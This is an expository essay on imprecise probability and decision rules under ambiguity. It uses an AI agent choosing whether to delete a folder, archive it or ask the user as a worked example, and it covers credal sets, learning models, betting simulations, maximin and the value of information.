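The remaining premise is that beliefs should not go further than the evidence. Peter Walley, whose 1991 book did much to establish the field, holds that when there is very little information, no amount of reasoning will reveal a most probable hypothesis or a uniquely reasonable act, so the sensible attitude is to suspend judgement. A precise agent can assign 0.5, but it must still find at least one side of any bet acceptable, because if one side has a negative expected value, the other has a positive one. An imprecise agent can find both sides unacceptable.

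Such an agent can also leave two acts unranked without treating them as equally good. If archiving became slightly better, an agent that had been indifferent between archiving and asking would now prefer archiving, but an agent that could not rank them might still be unable to.

William James thought that people may believe what they like so long as it is consistent with their evidence. On that view, an agent does nothing wrong by using 0.2 without a special reason. This is reasonable for people's private opinions, but less so for a product that handles many users' files, because the designer's arbitrary choice affects all of them.

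The width of a set is an unreliable measure of how little the agent knows, because plentiful evidence can also produce a wide set if it conflicts. The records from the two workplaces could each cover thousands of requests, and the agent's interval would still run from 0.05 to 0.6. The Encyclopedia describes the same problem with two equally reliable witnesses who disagree about which way a coin is biased.

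### White's coin

Roger White devised a puzzle in which an imprecise agent seems to react to irrelevant information. The agent has no idea whether a statement X is true. Someone who does know writes whichever of X and "not X" is true on the heads side of a fair coin, and the other on the tails side. They paint over the heads and tails markings so that nobody can see which side is heads, then toss the coin. It lands with X facing up.

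Before the toss, the agent's probability for heads was exactly 1/2. Now the agent knows that the coin landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false, so its probability for heads must equal its probability for X. Since its probabilities for X run from 0 to 1, its probabilities for heads now do too. The same would have happened if "not X" had landed facing up. When probabilities spread out like this whatever the agent learns, it is called dilation. White considers this absurd, because seeing an unfamiliar statement on a coin does not seem to be evidence about how the coin landed. It is also odd for the agent to start at 1/2 if it knows beforehand that its probability will spread to the whole range.

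The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that what the agent sees is irrelevant only if the probability of X is exactly 1/2. Seeing X would prove that the coin had landed heads to someone sure that X was true, and tails to someone sure that X was false. An agent that knows nothing about X cannot rule out either, and the set represents both possibilities. Each distribution in the set also responds differently to the two possible results. A distribution that gave X a probability of 0.9 gives heads 0.9 after the agent sees X, and 0.1 after it sees "not X". Averaged over the possible results, each distribution's probability for heads stays at 1/2. The intervals are the same after either result because they leave out which distribution gives which value.

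This reply seems to answer the objection that the set is an incoherent description of belief. The change could still do harm, though, because an agent that acts on its lower expectations may well behave differently after the toss.

### Measuring accuracy

Another objection comes from attempts to measure how accurate beliefs are. A scoring rule gives a belief a penalty that depends on what turns out to be true. Under one common rule, the Brier score, an agent that gives "delete" a probability of q gets a penalty of (1 − q)² if the user meant "delete" and q² if not. The rule is strictly proper, which means an agent with a probability of q expects a smaller penalty from q than from any other number. A rule without this property could give an agent a reason to change its probability without learning anything new.

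In 2012, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed that no scoring rule whose penalties are real numbers can be strictly proper for imprecise probabilities. Schoenfield later gave a simple version of the result. The Brier score can be used to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a rule also gives penalties to an imprecise belief about "delete". There are three possibilities:

| Penalty if "delete" is right | Penalty if "delete" is wrong | Compared with a precise probability |
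|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.36 | Worse in both cases than 0.55, which gets 0.2025 and 0.3025 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | The same in both cases as 0.5 |
| 0.16 | 0.25 | Better in both cases than 0.55 |

In the top row, the agent could guarantee itself a lower penalty by switching to a number. In the middle row, the rule gives the agent's belief the same penalties as a number. In the bottom row, a precise agent with a probability of 0.55 could guarantee itself a lower penalty by switching to the imprecise belief, so the rule no longer supports precise agents. Any other pair of penalties would fall into one of these three groups.

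The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this as a serious failing. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler found a neater proof and proposed a weaker property that a rule for imprecise probabilities can satisfy. Carr and Konek have made other suggestions, but there is no settled method. This could matter if designers train a model by scoring the probabilities it reports. If the scoring penalty worked properly for single numbers, the model would never need to report an interval to score well.

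But the result has little bearing on what the evidence supports. In the top row, 0.55 does better because of the penalties the rule assigned to the imprecise belief, and nothing in the user's past behaviour favours it. Someone who thinks belief should follow evidence could reasonably conclude that a single penalty is the wrong way to assess a set.

### Learning from past requests

A set must also change sensibly as records accumulate. A standard model uses Beta distributions, which describe uncertainty about a long-run frequency. A Beta distribution has two parameters, a and b, that act like counts of imaginary earlier cases. If an agent starts with Beta(a, b) and then sees n requests, k of which meant "archive", its probability that the next request means "archive" is (a + k) / (a + b + n). Beta(1, 1) is called the flat prior because it makes every frequency equally likely at the start.

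Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, in the case of two readings, starts with all the Beta distributions whose parameters add up to a fixed number s. The lower probability of "archive" is then k / (n + s) and the upper probability is (k + s) / (n + s). With s = 2, the results are:

| Records | Lower probability of "archive" | Upper probability of "archive" | Flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
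| 8 archive requests in 10 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.75 |
| 80 archive requests in 100 | 0.784 | 0.804 | 0.794 |

The last two rows have the same proportion, but the interval's width shrinks from about 0.167 to 0.02 as the evidence grows. In the folder example, asking is at least as good as archiving throughout both intervals, so the agent asks after either record. The model assumes that the requests come from a stable source and that the agent found out what each one meant. It also needs a value for s. With s = 100, the interval after 8 archive requests in 10 would run from about 0.07 to 0.98.

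An agent that starts with every Beta distribution, with no limit on s, cannot learn, even though leaving s unlimited may seem more honest. This problem is called belief inertia. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, point out that such an agent has an interval from 0 to 1 before it sees any coin tosses, and still has it after seeing 100 heads in a row. For any amount of evidence, the set contains distributions that the evidence barely changes. For example, Beta(1, 1,000,000) still gives heads a probability of only about 0.0001 after the 100 heads.

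Inertia can affect clarifying questions too. Suppose an agent's probabilities for "delete" range from 0 to 1 inclusive. A completely reliable answer would settle the matter, but an answer that is right only 99% of the time, perhaps because users sometimes misread the question, would leave the interval unchanged. A distribution that gives "delete" a probability of 0 or 1 still does so after the update, and the other distributions still fill the range between. If the agent had started with the set from 0.05 to 0.6, the answer "delete" would have moved it to between about 0.84 and 0.99.

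Inertia did not trouble Walley. He thought that both the set expressing complete ignorance and the state it models are trivial, and that sets close to it can still change in response to evidence. Susanna Rinard goes further and concludes that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. On either view, a designer cannot safely choose the widest possible set just because it seems the most modest. Narrowing the set is not always enough, since Peden and colleagues note that a set from 0.1 to 0.9 is also inert if the distributions at its ends do not change with the evidence.

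### The ambiguity dilemma

Even sets that do learn can learn slowly. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, by Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, describes simulations that measured how much this hurts players' results. They published the simulations in full as *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (2024). They programmed players to bet on a coin of unknown bias. In each game, a player saw four tosses and could then bet on the fifth or decline, for a certain payoff of 0. A bet on heads cost δ and a bet on tails cost 1 − δ, with a new δ drawn between 0 and 1 for each game. Either bet paid 1 if it won. Players remembered all earlier tosses, and each test lasted 1,000 games. The coin's probability of heads was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

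A precise player with a flat prior competed against imprecise players that used nine decision rules. Averaged over the games and the coins' biases, the precise player earned significantly more. Some imprecise players matched it on some coins, but none ever did better. The researchers call this the ambiguity dilemma, because a wider set of probabilities represents ignorance more faithfully but leads to worse decisions.

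A follow-up, *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024), reports the players' choices in more detail. It used a set ranging from Beta(1, 99) to Beta(99, 1) and ran 1,000 tests for each coin. The table shows the average number of each kind of choice per test when the probability of heads was 0.9. A player who knew this probability would have bet on heads about 900 times and on tails about 100 times.

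| Player | How it chooses | Heads | Tails | No bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | Highest expected payoff | 899 | 101 | 0 |
| Optimist | Three quarters upper expectation, one quarter lower | 869 | 131 | 0 |
| Regret | Smallest possible shortfall from the best act | 856 | 119 | 25 |
| Pessimist | One quarter upper expectation, three quarters lower | 850 | 112 | 38 |
| Opportunity risk | Average and lower expectation, with more weight on the lower when the interval is wide | 840 | 102 | 58 |
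| Maximin | Highest lower expectation | 830 | 93 | 77 |
| Dominance | Random choice when no act is clearly better | 830 | 93 | 77 random choices |
| Maximum entropy | Expected payoff at the probability closest to 0.5 | 835 | 165 | 0 |

For example, after 24 heads in 25 tosses, the imprecise players' probabilities for heads still ranged from 0.2 to 0.984. With δ at 0.55, the optimist bet on heads, the maximum entropy player bet on tails, the dominance player chose at random, and the others did not bet. The player with the flat prior would bet on heads, because that prior gives heads a probability of about 0.93.

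Caution did not protect the imprecise players from losing money overall. The player with the flat prior was least often in the position of having lost more than it had won. The regret and pessimist players came close, the maximin player did worse, and the dominance player did worst by a wide margin. Declining a bet costs nothing directly, but a player that declines many good bets has smaller winnings to offset its unavoidable losses.

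The follow-up also tested Dempster–Shafer theory, a related approach that can assign some of the evidence to "heads or tails" without dividing it between the two. Its intervals narrowed slightly faster. After the same 25 tosses, the interval for heads ran from about 0.206 to 0.976. The faster narrowing made no detectable difference to the players' results.

### Two attempts to escape the dilemma

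Peden and colleagues then examined two other ways of learning. Alpha Cut discards any distribution that gave the evidence less than a chosen fraction, which they set at 75%, of the probability given by the distribution that predicted it best. An agent using this method can start with every Beta distribution and still learn, but it learns strangely. A single head makes it discard the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Its interval for the probability of heads jumps to between 0.75 and 1, and is still there after 200 heads in a row.

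The method can also lead to a guaranteed loss. In one example, the player has seen three heads and one tail, and can buy separate bets on heads and tails for 0.6 each. It buys both, paying 1.2 for a certain return of 1. In the simulations, a player using the method did no better than an ordinary imprecise player with the optimist rule.

The other method, called Calibration, derives intervals from the confidence intervals of classical statistics. Combined with the optimist rule and a very permissive significance level of 0.5, it matched the flat prior even though it started from an interval of 0 to 1. However, an agent using it can accept a series of bets over time that is certain to lose money, unless it takes special precautions. Peden and colleagues conclude that none of the theories they examined represents ignorance better than a single prior without some loss of performance, coherence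 or both, but they have no proof that such a theory is impossible.

### How much the simulations show

The loss depends on how long the agent keeps learning. A maximin player declines to bet whenever δ falls inside its interval for heads, so its chance of declining equals the interval's width. This chance is about 94% in the first game, 49% in the twentieth and 16% in the hundredth. With a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a player who knew the bias could expect to win about 410 over 1,000 games. The maximin player gives up roughly 8 of this, or 2%. In the first 20 games, however, it gives up nearly half of what it could have won. The dilemma is therefore a much larger problem for an agent that has only a few past requests to learn from than for one that will serve the same user for years.

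The slow learning also comes from the particular distributions in the set. Each one in the range from Beta(1, 99) to Beta(99, 1) counts as much as 100 earlier tosses, while the flat prior counts as much as two. After k heads in n tosses, the optimist player bets on heads exactly when δ is below the midpoint of its interval, which is (50 + k) / (100 + n). A precise player with the prior Beta(50, 50) would assign heads that same probability and make the same bets, so the optimist's poor performance is not due to its using a set.

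The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 gives a very different result. The midpoint of its interval is (1 + k) / (2 + n), which is the flat prior's probability, so an optimist with this set would make the same bets as the flat-prior player, even though the set's probabilities for the first toss cover the whole range from 0 to 1. Wide uncertainty about the next toss therefore does not have to mean slow learning.

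The set with s = 2 allows a narrower range of probabilities that the coin's bias is between 0.4 and 0.6. None of its distributions gives this a probability above 0.2, whereas those in the set used in the simulations range from almost 0 to about 0.95. A designer who wants the agent to be undecided about that question as well would have to include more stubborn distributions and accept slower learning. So the trade-off remains, but it depends on which questions the agent needs to be undecided about.

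The flat prior was also hard to beat in this test, because the five biases were evenly spread between 0.1 and 0.9, which is close to a uniform distribution. Radzvilas and colleagues acknowledge that many other precise priors would lose to the imprecise players, and that biased priors did serious short-run damage in earlier work. A language model's starting probability for "delete" need not resemble a flat prior, and the model could be both confident and wrong.

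They also suggest that the flat prior would do badly if players bet on the proportion of heads in all 5,000 tosses of a test. They say that the flat-prior player would be confident that the proportion is near one half. This is a mistake, because under a flat prior every number of heads from 0 to 5,000 is equally likely. Only a player already fairly sure the coin was fair would have that confidence.

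Radzvilas and colleagues suggest that the choice between a single prior and a set of priors should depend on the purpose. They do not think their results refute imprecise probabilities, but they suggest that developers who want an AI system to make successful practical decisions might prefer a single prior. However, their game differs from the folder example in two ways that matter for this advice. No bet could lose more than 1, while a mistaken deletion loses 100, so the simulations do not test whether slow learning prevents rare disasters. The players also saw every toss whether or not they bet, whereas an agent that deletes or archives a folder without asking may never find out what the user meant. An agent that asks usually does find out, so an imprecise agent that asks more often at the start could collect records faster than a precise agent that acts on its first guess.

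## Rules for choosing with a set of probabilities

When the distributions in a credal set favour different acts, the agent needs a further rule for choosing. The folder example illustrates the main candidates. As before, the probability p that the user meant "delete" lies between 0.05 and 0.6. The expected utility is 10 − 6p for archiving, 110p − 100 for deleting, and 9 for asking. In the table, E(a) is the expected utility of act a under a given distribution, and the minimum and maximum are taken over the credal set.

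| Rule | Formula | Result for the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected utility | Choose the act with the highest min E(a) | Ask |
| Maximax | Choose the act with the highest max E(a) | Archive |
| Hurwicz | Choose the act with the highest w × max E(a) + (1 − w) × min E(a) | Archive if w is above about 0.79, otherwise ask |
| Minimax regret | Choose the act with the lowest max of (best available E − E(a)) | Ask |
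| Interval dominance | Permit a unless some b has min E(b) > max E(a) | Archive or ask |
| Maximality | Permit a unless some b has E(b) > E(a) under every distribution | Archive or ask |
| E-admissibility | Permit a if it has the highest E under at least one distribution | Archive or ask |

### Rules that rank the acts

Maximin expected utility ranks acts by their lower expectations, and maximax, the optimistic agent's rule, ranks them by their upper expectations. The Hurwicz rule ranks them by a weighted average of the two, with weight w on the upper expectation. Archiving then scores 6.4 + 3.3w, which exceeds the score of 9 for asking when w is above about 0.79. The "optimist" in the betting simulations used a weight of 0.75, so it would ask here.

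Minimax regret picks the act whose largest possible shortfall from the best act under the same distribution is smallest. Asking falls short by at most 0.7, when p is 0.05 and archiving is worth 9.7. Archiving falls short by up to 2.6, when p is 0.6. The agent therefore asks, but its choice can depend on options that it turns down. Suppose it could also add the folder to a backup run that will close before the user could answer a question. This is worth 13 if the user meant "archive" and −7 if the user meant "delete". At p = 0.05 the backup is worth 12, so asking now falls short by 3. The largest shortfall is still 2.6 for archiving and is 8 for the backup, so the agent now archives instead of asking.

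*Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring 2009) defends this behaviour. It argues that a rational response to unknown probabilities aims for robustness rather than avoidance of the unknown, and that a robust choice legitimately depends on which other options are available. That may be right for a person who can see all the options, but it would be awkward for an AI agent, since giving it a new tool could stop it from asking clarifying questions about tasks where it never uses the tool.

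### Rules that permit several acts

The other three rules may leave more than one act standing. Interval dominance compares whole ranges, and deleting is out because its best case, −34, is below the worst case of either alternative. Maximality compares two acts under the same distribution each time. Archiving minus asking comes to 1 − 6p, which runs from 0.7 down to −2.6, so neither act beats the other throughout. E-admissibility permits both because each is best somewhere in the set. (The Caprice rule that Williams applies to vague words is the same idea, applied to a set without the values in between.)

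These rules can disagree when there are more options. Troffaes shows this with the coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7. The options include the three bets described earlier, a sure payment of 2.35, and a bet that pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. Interval dominance permits the last bet because its highest expected payoff, 2.78, is above the sure 2.35. Maximality rules it out because the simple bet that pays 4 on heads has a higher expected payoff at every probability of heads below 0.75, which includes the coin's whole range.

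The sure payment of 2.35 shows how maximality differs from E-admissibility. The bet on tails is worth more than the sure payment if the probability of heads is below about 0.41, and the bet paying 3 on heads and 2 on tails is worth more if that probability is above 0.35. At least one bet is therefore worth more than the sure payment whatever the probability of heads, so E-admissibility excludes the sure payment. Maximality permits it because no single bet is worth more at every probability in the set, and maximin selects it.

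The same thing can happen to a clarifying question. Suppose interruptions are so disruptive that asking is worth only 4.2 on either reading, and p could be anything from 0 to 1. Archiving is better than asking if p is below about 0.967, and deleting is better than asking if p is above about 0.947, so no single probability makes asking the best act. Asking is still the best act under maximin, because its worst case is 4.2, compared with 4 for archiving and −100 for deleting.

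Troffaes proves that every E-admissible act is maximal and that every maximal act survives interval dominance. The maximin choice is always maximal, though it may not be E-admissible. Under the three permissive rules, shrinking the credal set never adds a permitted act. For example, if the agent learned that p was between 0.05 and 0.15, these rules would go from permitting both archiving and asking to permitting only archiving. Maximin lacks this property and would switch from asking to archiving.

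Maximality and E-admissibility select the same acts when there are only two acts, or when the agent may choose at random between acts with fixed probabilities. In the coin example, taking the bet on tails with probability 0.2 and the 3-or-2 bet with probability 0.8 gives an expected 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, which beats the sure payment under every distribution. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that comparing acts in pairs can still fail to identify the acts that are best for some distribution if the credal set is convex but leaves out part of its boundary.

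### Choosing among the permitted acts

*Skeptical inferences in multi-label ranking with sets of probabilities* (2022) uses maximality and E-admissibility to make predictions. When uncertainty is high, the method returns several predictions, which are guaranteed to include the best one if the true distribution is in the credal set. This is useful when the output goes to a person. But an agent deciding what to do with a folder has to take one action, and the method may return both "archive" and "ask" without choosing between them.

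Jon Williamson argues that treating options as incomparable leads to paralysis, which counts against using sets of probabilities to represent beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that being able to represent options as incomparable was one of the reasons for using sets. This seems a fair reply about belief, but a designer still has to give the agent a way to choose, such as picking at random, applying maximin to the permitted acts, or using a default.

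Savochkin, in *Mistake Aversion and a Theory of Robust Decision Making*, describes a rule under which the agent discards any option that cannot guarantee a certain level of utility relative to a given default under every plausible distribution. In the folder example, suppose an option may fall short of the default by no more than 0.5. If the default is archiving, the agent discards asking, which could fall short by 0.7. If the default is asking, it discards archiving, which could fall short by 2.6. The credal set is the same in both cases, so which option the agent discards depends on the default.

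"Ask whenever more than one act is permitted" is an added policy of this kind. Neither the credal set nor E-admissibility implies it. In the example where asking is worth 4.2, E-admissibility permits archiving and deleting but forbids asking, so an agent with this policy would take an act that its own rule excludes. The policy would also make the agent ask about two harmless ways of naming the archive if each was best under some distribution. It would let the agent delete without asking if every value of p in its set was above 109/110, however badly chosen the set was.

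The policy might still be good, but a designer could give a precise agent a similar one, such as asking whenever its best two acts score within 1 point or its preferred act is irreversible. If agents with the added policy turn out to be safer, the policy may be part of the reason.

### The axioms behind maximin

Maximin does not need an extra policy, except to break exact ties. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out what an agent's preferences must be like for it to behave this way. Their axioms also cover acts that use a lottery with known odds to choose between other acts. In plain words, they are:

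- **Weak order:** the agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings are transitive.
- **Continuity:** if f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse.
- **Monotonicity:** if f does at least as well as g whatever the user meant, then f is at least as good as g.
- **Certainty-independence:** mixing two acts with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
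- **Uncertainty aversion:** if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- **Non-degeneracy:** the agent is not indifferent between all acts.

An agent satisfies the first five axioms if and only if it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions. The sixth axiom makes this set unique.

Expected utility theory uses a stronger axiom, independence, in place of certainty-independence. Under independence, mixing two acts with any third act leaves their ranking unchanged, even if the third act's outcome is uncertain. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this ignores hedging. Suppose the user meant either "delete" or "archive", and the probability of "delete" is between 0.2 and 0.8. One bet pays 10 if the user meant "delete" and another pays 10 if the user meant "archive". Each has a lowest expected value of 2, so a maximin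 agent is indifferent between them. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose a bet, its expected payoff is 5 whatever the user meant. It therefore prefers the coin toss to either bet, because the uncertainties cancel out. Independence would require it to find the coin toss only as good as each bet.

The maximin rule differs from expected-utility maximization only in allowing a preference for hedging, which means preferring an even mixture of two equally good acts to either act alone. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) report in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* that if a maximin agent never has this preference, its set contains just one distribution, and the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer.

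Among the permissive rules, maximality violates the first axiom because the agent no longer ranks every pair of acts. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) points out that E-admissibility defines the permitted acts directly, without an explicit preference relation.

The axioms show that maximin is a consistent way to choose, but they assume that the agent likes to hedge and do not establish that it should. They also leave the meaning of the set of probabilities unclear, because Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set from the agent's preferences and not from its evidence.

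### Separating belief from caution

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, criticise maximin for not separating an agent's information from its caution. An agent that behaves as though it had a wider set than another might have less information, or it might have the same information and be more cautious. If we stipulate that the set contains exactly the distributions the agent considers relevant, maximin allows only the most extreme degree of caution.

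Their alternative has two parts. The agent has a second-order distribution μ over the possible probabilities, which represents its information. It also has an increasing function φ, which represents its attitude to not knowing the probabilities. The value of an act is

V(a) = the average, weighted by μ, of φ(E(a)).

If φ is a straight line, the agent averages the probabilities and maximizes expected utility. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as expected utility rises, low expected utilities count for more than high ones and the agent is averse to unknown probabilities. Klibanoff and colleagues derive one form, φ(x) = −(1/α)e^(−αx), where a larger α means more aversion.

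To apply this to the folder, suppose the agent is 90% confident that the user resembles the first workplace, where p is 0.05, and 10% confident that the user resembles the second, where p is 0.6. Archiving is worth 9.7 in the first case and 6.4 in the second. The table gives the sure payoff the agent would find exactly as good as archiving.

| Aversion (α) | Archiving is as good as a sure | Choice |
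|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight line) | 9.37 | Archive |
| 0.25 | 9.22 | Archive |
| 1 | 8.42 | Ask |
| 3 | 7.17 | Ask |
| No limit | 6.40 | Ask |

The agent switches to asking when α is just under 0.5. Its information is the same in every row, so here its ambiguity aversion makes it ask. The last row has the same value as maximin, which Klibanoff and colleagues describe as the case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

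A designer might find this model attractive because it allows moderate caution without letting an unlikely distribution determine the choice by itself. But it requires the weights of 90% and 10%, and someone who adopted a credal set because the evidence supported no such weights will not want to supply them. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives the model a later foundation and studies the case where the agent believes that data could reveal the true distribution. This would suit an agent that expects hundreds of requests from the same user, but it is harder to apply to a request that will never be repeated.

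### Whether a single distribution would choose the same act

People who say that imprecise agents are more cautious often have maximin in mind. But in a single choice, some precise agent would usually do the same thing as the maximin agent. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) explains this by treating the decision as a game. The agent picks an act, and an opponent called Nature picks a distribution from the credal set to make the agent do as badly as possible.

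A least favourable prior is a distribution in the credal set under which the best act has the lowest expected value. Grünwald and Dawid prove that such a prior exists, and that the maximin act is a best act under it, if there are finitely many outcomes and acts, the credal set is closed and convex, and the agent may randomize. In the folder example, the expected value of the best act falls from 9.7 at p = 0.05 to 9 at p = 1/6 and stays at 9 up to p = 0.6. Every p from 1/6 to 0.6 is therefore least favourable, and asking is best under all of them (tied with archiving at 1/6). A precise agent with p = 0.3 would make the same choice as the maximin agent.

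Statisticians use this result to find cautious rules. *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025) covers how to pick the best treatment after a randomized trial. It first finds a least favourable prior, then derives the minimax-regret choice as the best response to that prior.

However, *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) notes that the theorem fails without randomized procedures. In the expensive question example, when asking was worth 4.2, a maximin agent that could not randomize would ask, although no single probability made asking best. An agent that can randomize does better by archiving with a probability of about 94.8% and deleting with a probability of about 5.2%, which gives an expected value of 4.31 whatever the user meant. But this supposedly cautious agent then sometimes deletes the folder without asking. Few designers would want that,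 and if they forbid randomizing, imprecision can make a difference even in a single choice.

"A best act" can also mean one that ties with others. Grünwald and Dawid give the example of guessing which of two outcomes will occur, with no information about which is more likely. The least favourable prior is 50:50, under which every way of guessing is equally good, but only an even random guess is maximin. Similarly, the least favourable prior for the mixture of archiving and deleting is p = 0.948, and for a precise agent with that probability, always archiving would be just as good as the mixture.

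The least favourable prior also depends on the payoffs, so it is not much like a belief. Suppose a similar request arrives while the user is away, with p again between 0.05 and 0.6, and a colleague needs disk space tonight. The agent can promise the space that the deletion would free, which is worth 10 if the user meant "delete" and 0 otherwise, or find space elsewhere, which is worth 1 either way. The promise's expected value could be as low as 0.5, so the maximin agent finds space elsewhere. A precise agent would find space elsewhere only if p was at most 0.1, but it would ask in the original example only if p was at least 1/6. No single probability fits both choices, and none fits the popular choices in Ellsberg's urn either.

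Learning can also reveal a difference between precise and maximin agents, because a prior chosen to match one of the maximin agent's decisions may fail to match the next. A precise agent with p = 0.2 asks, as the maximin agent does. If each then learns that there was no low-disk-space warning, the precise agent's probability falls to 0.125 and it archives, while the maximin agent's interval becomes roughly 0.03 to 0.46 and it still asks. This one observation doesn't rule out every precise prior, since an agent that started at 0.3 would have asked both times.

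Imprecision can matter when an agent makes several choices or updates its beliefs. Maximin also has a problem in these cases, because the plan that looks best at the start may not look best later.

### When maximin is too cautious

Maximin evaluates each action only at the end of the credal set where its expected value is lowest. Suppose the disk is failing, and archiving the folder immediately would save work worth 1,000 if the user wanted to keep it, but would be worth only 4 if the user wanted it deleted. Asking is worth the usual 9, because it would take too long to save most of the work. The agent's probabilities that the user meant "delete" run from 0.05 to 0.996, perhaps because it has records from one unusual office where nearly every such request meant that.

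Archiving is better than asking unless p is above about 0.995. Archiving is worth 950 at p = 0.05 and about 402 at p = 0.6, but slightly less than 8 at p = 0.996, so an agent using maximin asks and most of the work is lost. An agent using minimax regret would archive, because archiving could fall short of the best act by at most 1.6, compared with 941 for asking.

A designer could avoid this by removing the extreme distributions from the set. That requires judging which distributions are too implausible to include, which is close to giving them weights. Without such a judgement, maximin treats the odd office like a typical one.

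Maximin favours acts with a good worst case, and doing nothing has one only if its consequences are well known, so maximin does not always favour doing nothing. Suppose the disk is nearly full, and the probability that leaving the folder alone brings down a server is somewhere between 0 and 0.5. Leaving the folder alone is worth 5 if the server stays up and −50 if it goes down, so its lowest expected value is −22.5. Archiving has a lowest expected value of 6.4, so the agent archives if it cannot ask.

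The same rule can recommend the most dangerous act when the crash is worse. If the crash is worth −205 and the agent can only delete the folder or leave it alone, the agent will delete it, because the lowest expected value is −94.5 for deleting and −100 for leaving it alone. Asking did well in the original example only because the agent was sure that it would be worth 9.

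## Why an ambiguity-averse agent may refuse to ask

Unlike in the folder example, a real reply to a clarifying question may not settle the matter. An agent with precise probabilities still has no reason to avoid an unhelpful reply if hearing it takes no time or effort. A maximin agent may have such a reason, and might even pay to avoid the reply and then act without asking.

### Why free information helps a precise agent

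The standard result is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 about an agent that has to choose an act and can first learn which of several possible answers is true. Learning the answer is assumed not to reduce utility in itself. If the agent maximizes expected utility with a single probability distribution, learning first has at least as high an expected utility as choosing straight away, and a higher one if some possible answer would change the agent's choice.

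Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give a short proof. An agent that chooses straight away takes the same act whatever the answer would have been. An agent that learns first can take the best act for each answer, and for every answer this is at least as good as the act it would otherwise have taken. Averaging over the answers gives

Σₖ P(k) maxₐ E(a | k) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ P(k) E(a | k)

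where P(k) is the probability of answer k and E(a | k) is the expected utility of act a after that answer. The left side is the value of learning first, and the right side is the value of choosing now.

Suppose an instruction has two readings, A and D, and the agent knows that each has a probability of 1/2. It can act, which is worth 3 if the user meant A and −1 if the user meant D, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Acting without asking has an expected value of 1. If the agent asks and gets a clear answer, it acts only when the user meant A, which raises the expected value to 1.5. If the answer is right 80% of the time, the expected value of asking is 1.1. If the answer is right only 60% of the time, the agent will act whatever it hears, so the expected value is 1, the same as not asking. A poor answer is useless to this agent but does no harm on average, although any particular answer may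 mislead it.

The theorem assumes that the agent is certain it will conditionalize on what it learns and then maximize expected utility. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, doubts that AI agents will be certain of this. The theorem also assumes that the information is free, meaning that learning it changes neither the available acts nor their payoffs. If someone tells you who the murderer is before you read *Murder on the Orient Express*, to use Bradley and Steele's example, you pay nothing but enjoy the book less. The answer to a clarifying question is not free either if asking irritates the user.

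Finally, exactly one of the possible answers must be true, and the agent must be able to tell which one it has received. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye shows what can happen otherwise, using an unmarked clock whose single hand points to one of four positions, numbered 1 to 4 in order. A glance from a distance rules out only the position opposite the hand. If the hand is at 1, the observer thinks it could be at 1, 2 or 4, and gives "even" a probability of 2/3. The observer leans towards the wrong answer in the same way at every position. If a correct bet on odd or even wins 0.4 and a wrong one loses 0.6, an observer who looks will bet and lose 0.6, while one who does not look will decline to bet. So even an agent with precise probabilities can have a reason to avoid free evidence if it cannot tell exactly what evidence it has.

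### A reply in code

With a set of probabilities, the theorem can fail even when all the other assumptions hold. Bradley and Steele show this with an example about marbles in two urns, and their numbers also work for a clarifying question. In this version, the two readings and the payoffs stay the same, but the user replies with a code word. Either "yes" means A and "no" means D, or the other way round. The chance that "yes" means A is m. Because the agent has no evidence about m, its credal set includes every value from 0 to 1.

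Before the reply, the probability of A is 1/2 whatever m is, so the act's expected value is 1. After "yes", the probability of A is m, so the act's expected value is 4m − 1, which could be anything from −1 to 3. After "no", the probability of A is 1 − m and the act's expected value is 3 − 4m, which has the same range. A maximin agent does nothing after either reply, because the act's lowest expected value is −1.

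The agent can work out in advance that it will end up doing nothing and get 0 if it asks, but will act and expect 1 if it does not. It would therefore give up any payoff below 1 to avoid a reply, even if asking had no penalty. This is called information aversion.

The agent refuses to ask because of dilation, which merely looked odd in White's coin puzzle but here changes what the agent does. This counts against the hope that ambiguity aversion makes an agent safer, because the agent that refuses to ask goes ahead with an act that has an even chance of being wrong.

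### When real replies are like this

Users sometimes give answers that an agent can't interpret reliably. For example, an agent asks "Should I delete the folder or archive it?" and the user answers "yes" or sends a thumbs-up. "Don't you need these files?" is also a risky question, because people differ in whether "yes" means they need them. The answer "Do the usual" doesn't help an agent that has never seen what the user usually does.

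But an agent would rarely know nothing about what such a reply means. The table shows how a maximin agent would behave with other ranges for m. Not asking is worth 1 in every row.

| Chance that "yes" means A | After "yes" | After "no" | Lowest expected value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Do nothing | Do nothing | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Act | Act | 1 |
| 0.6 to 1 | Act | Do nothing | 0.7 |
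| 0.9 to 1 | Act | Do nothing | 1.3 |
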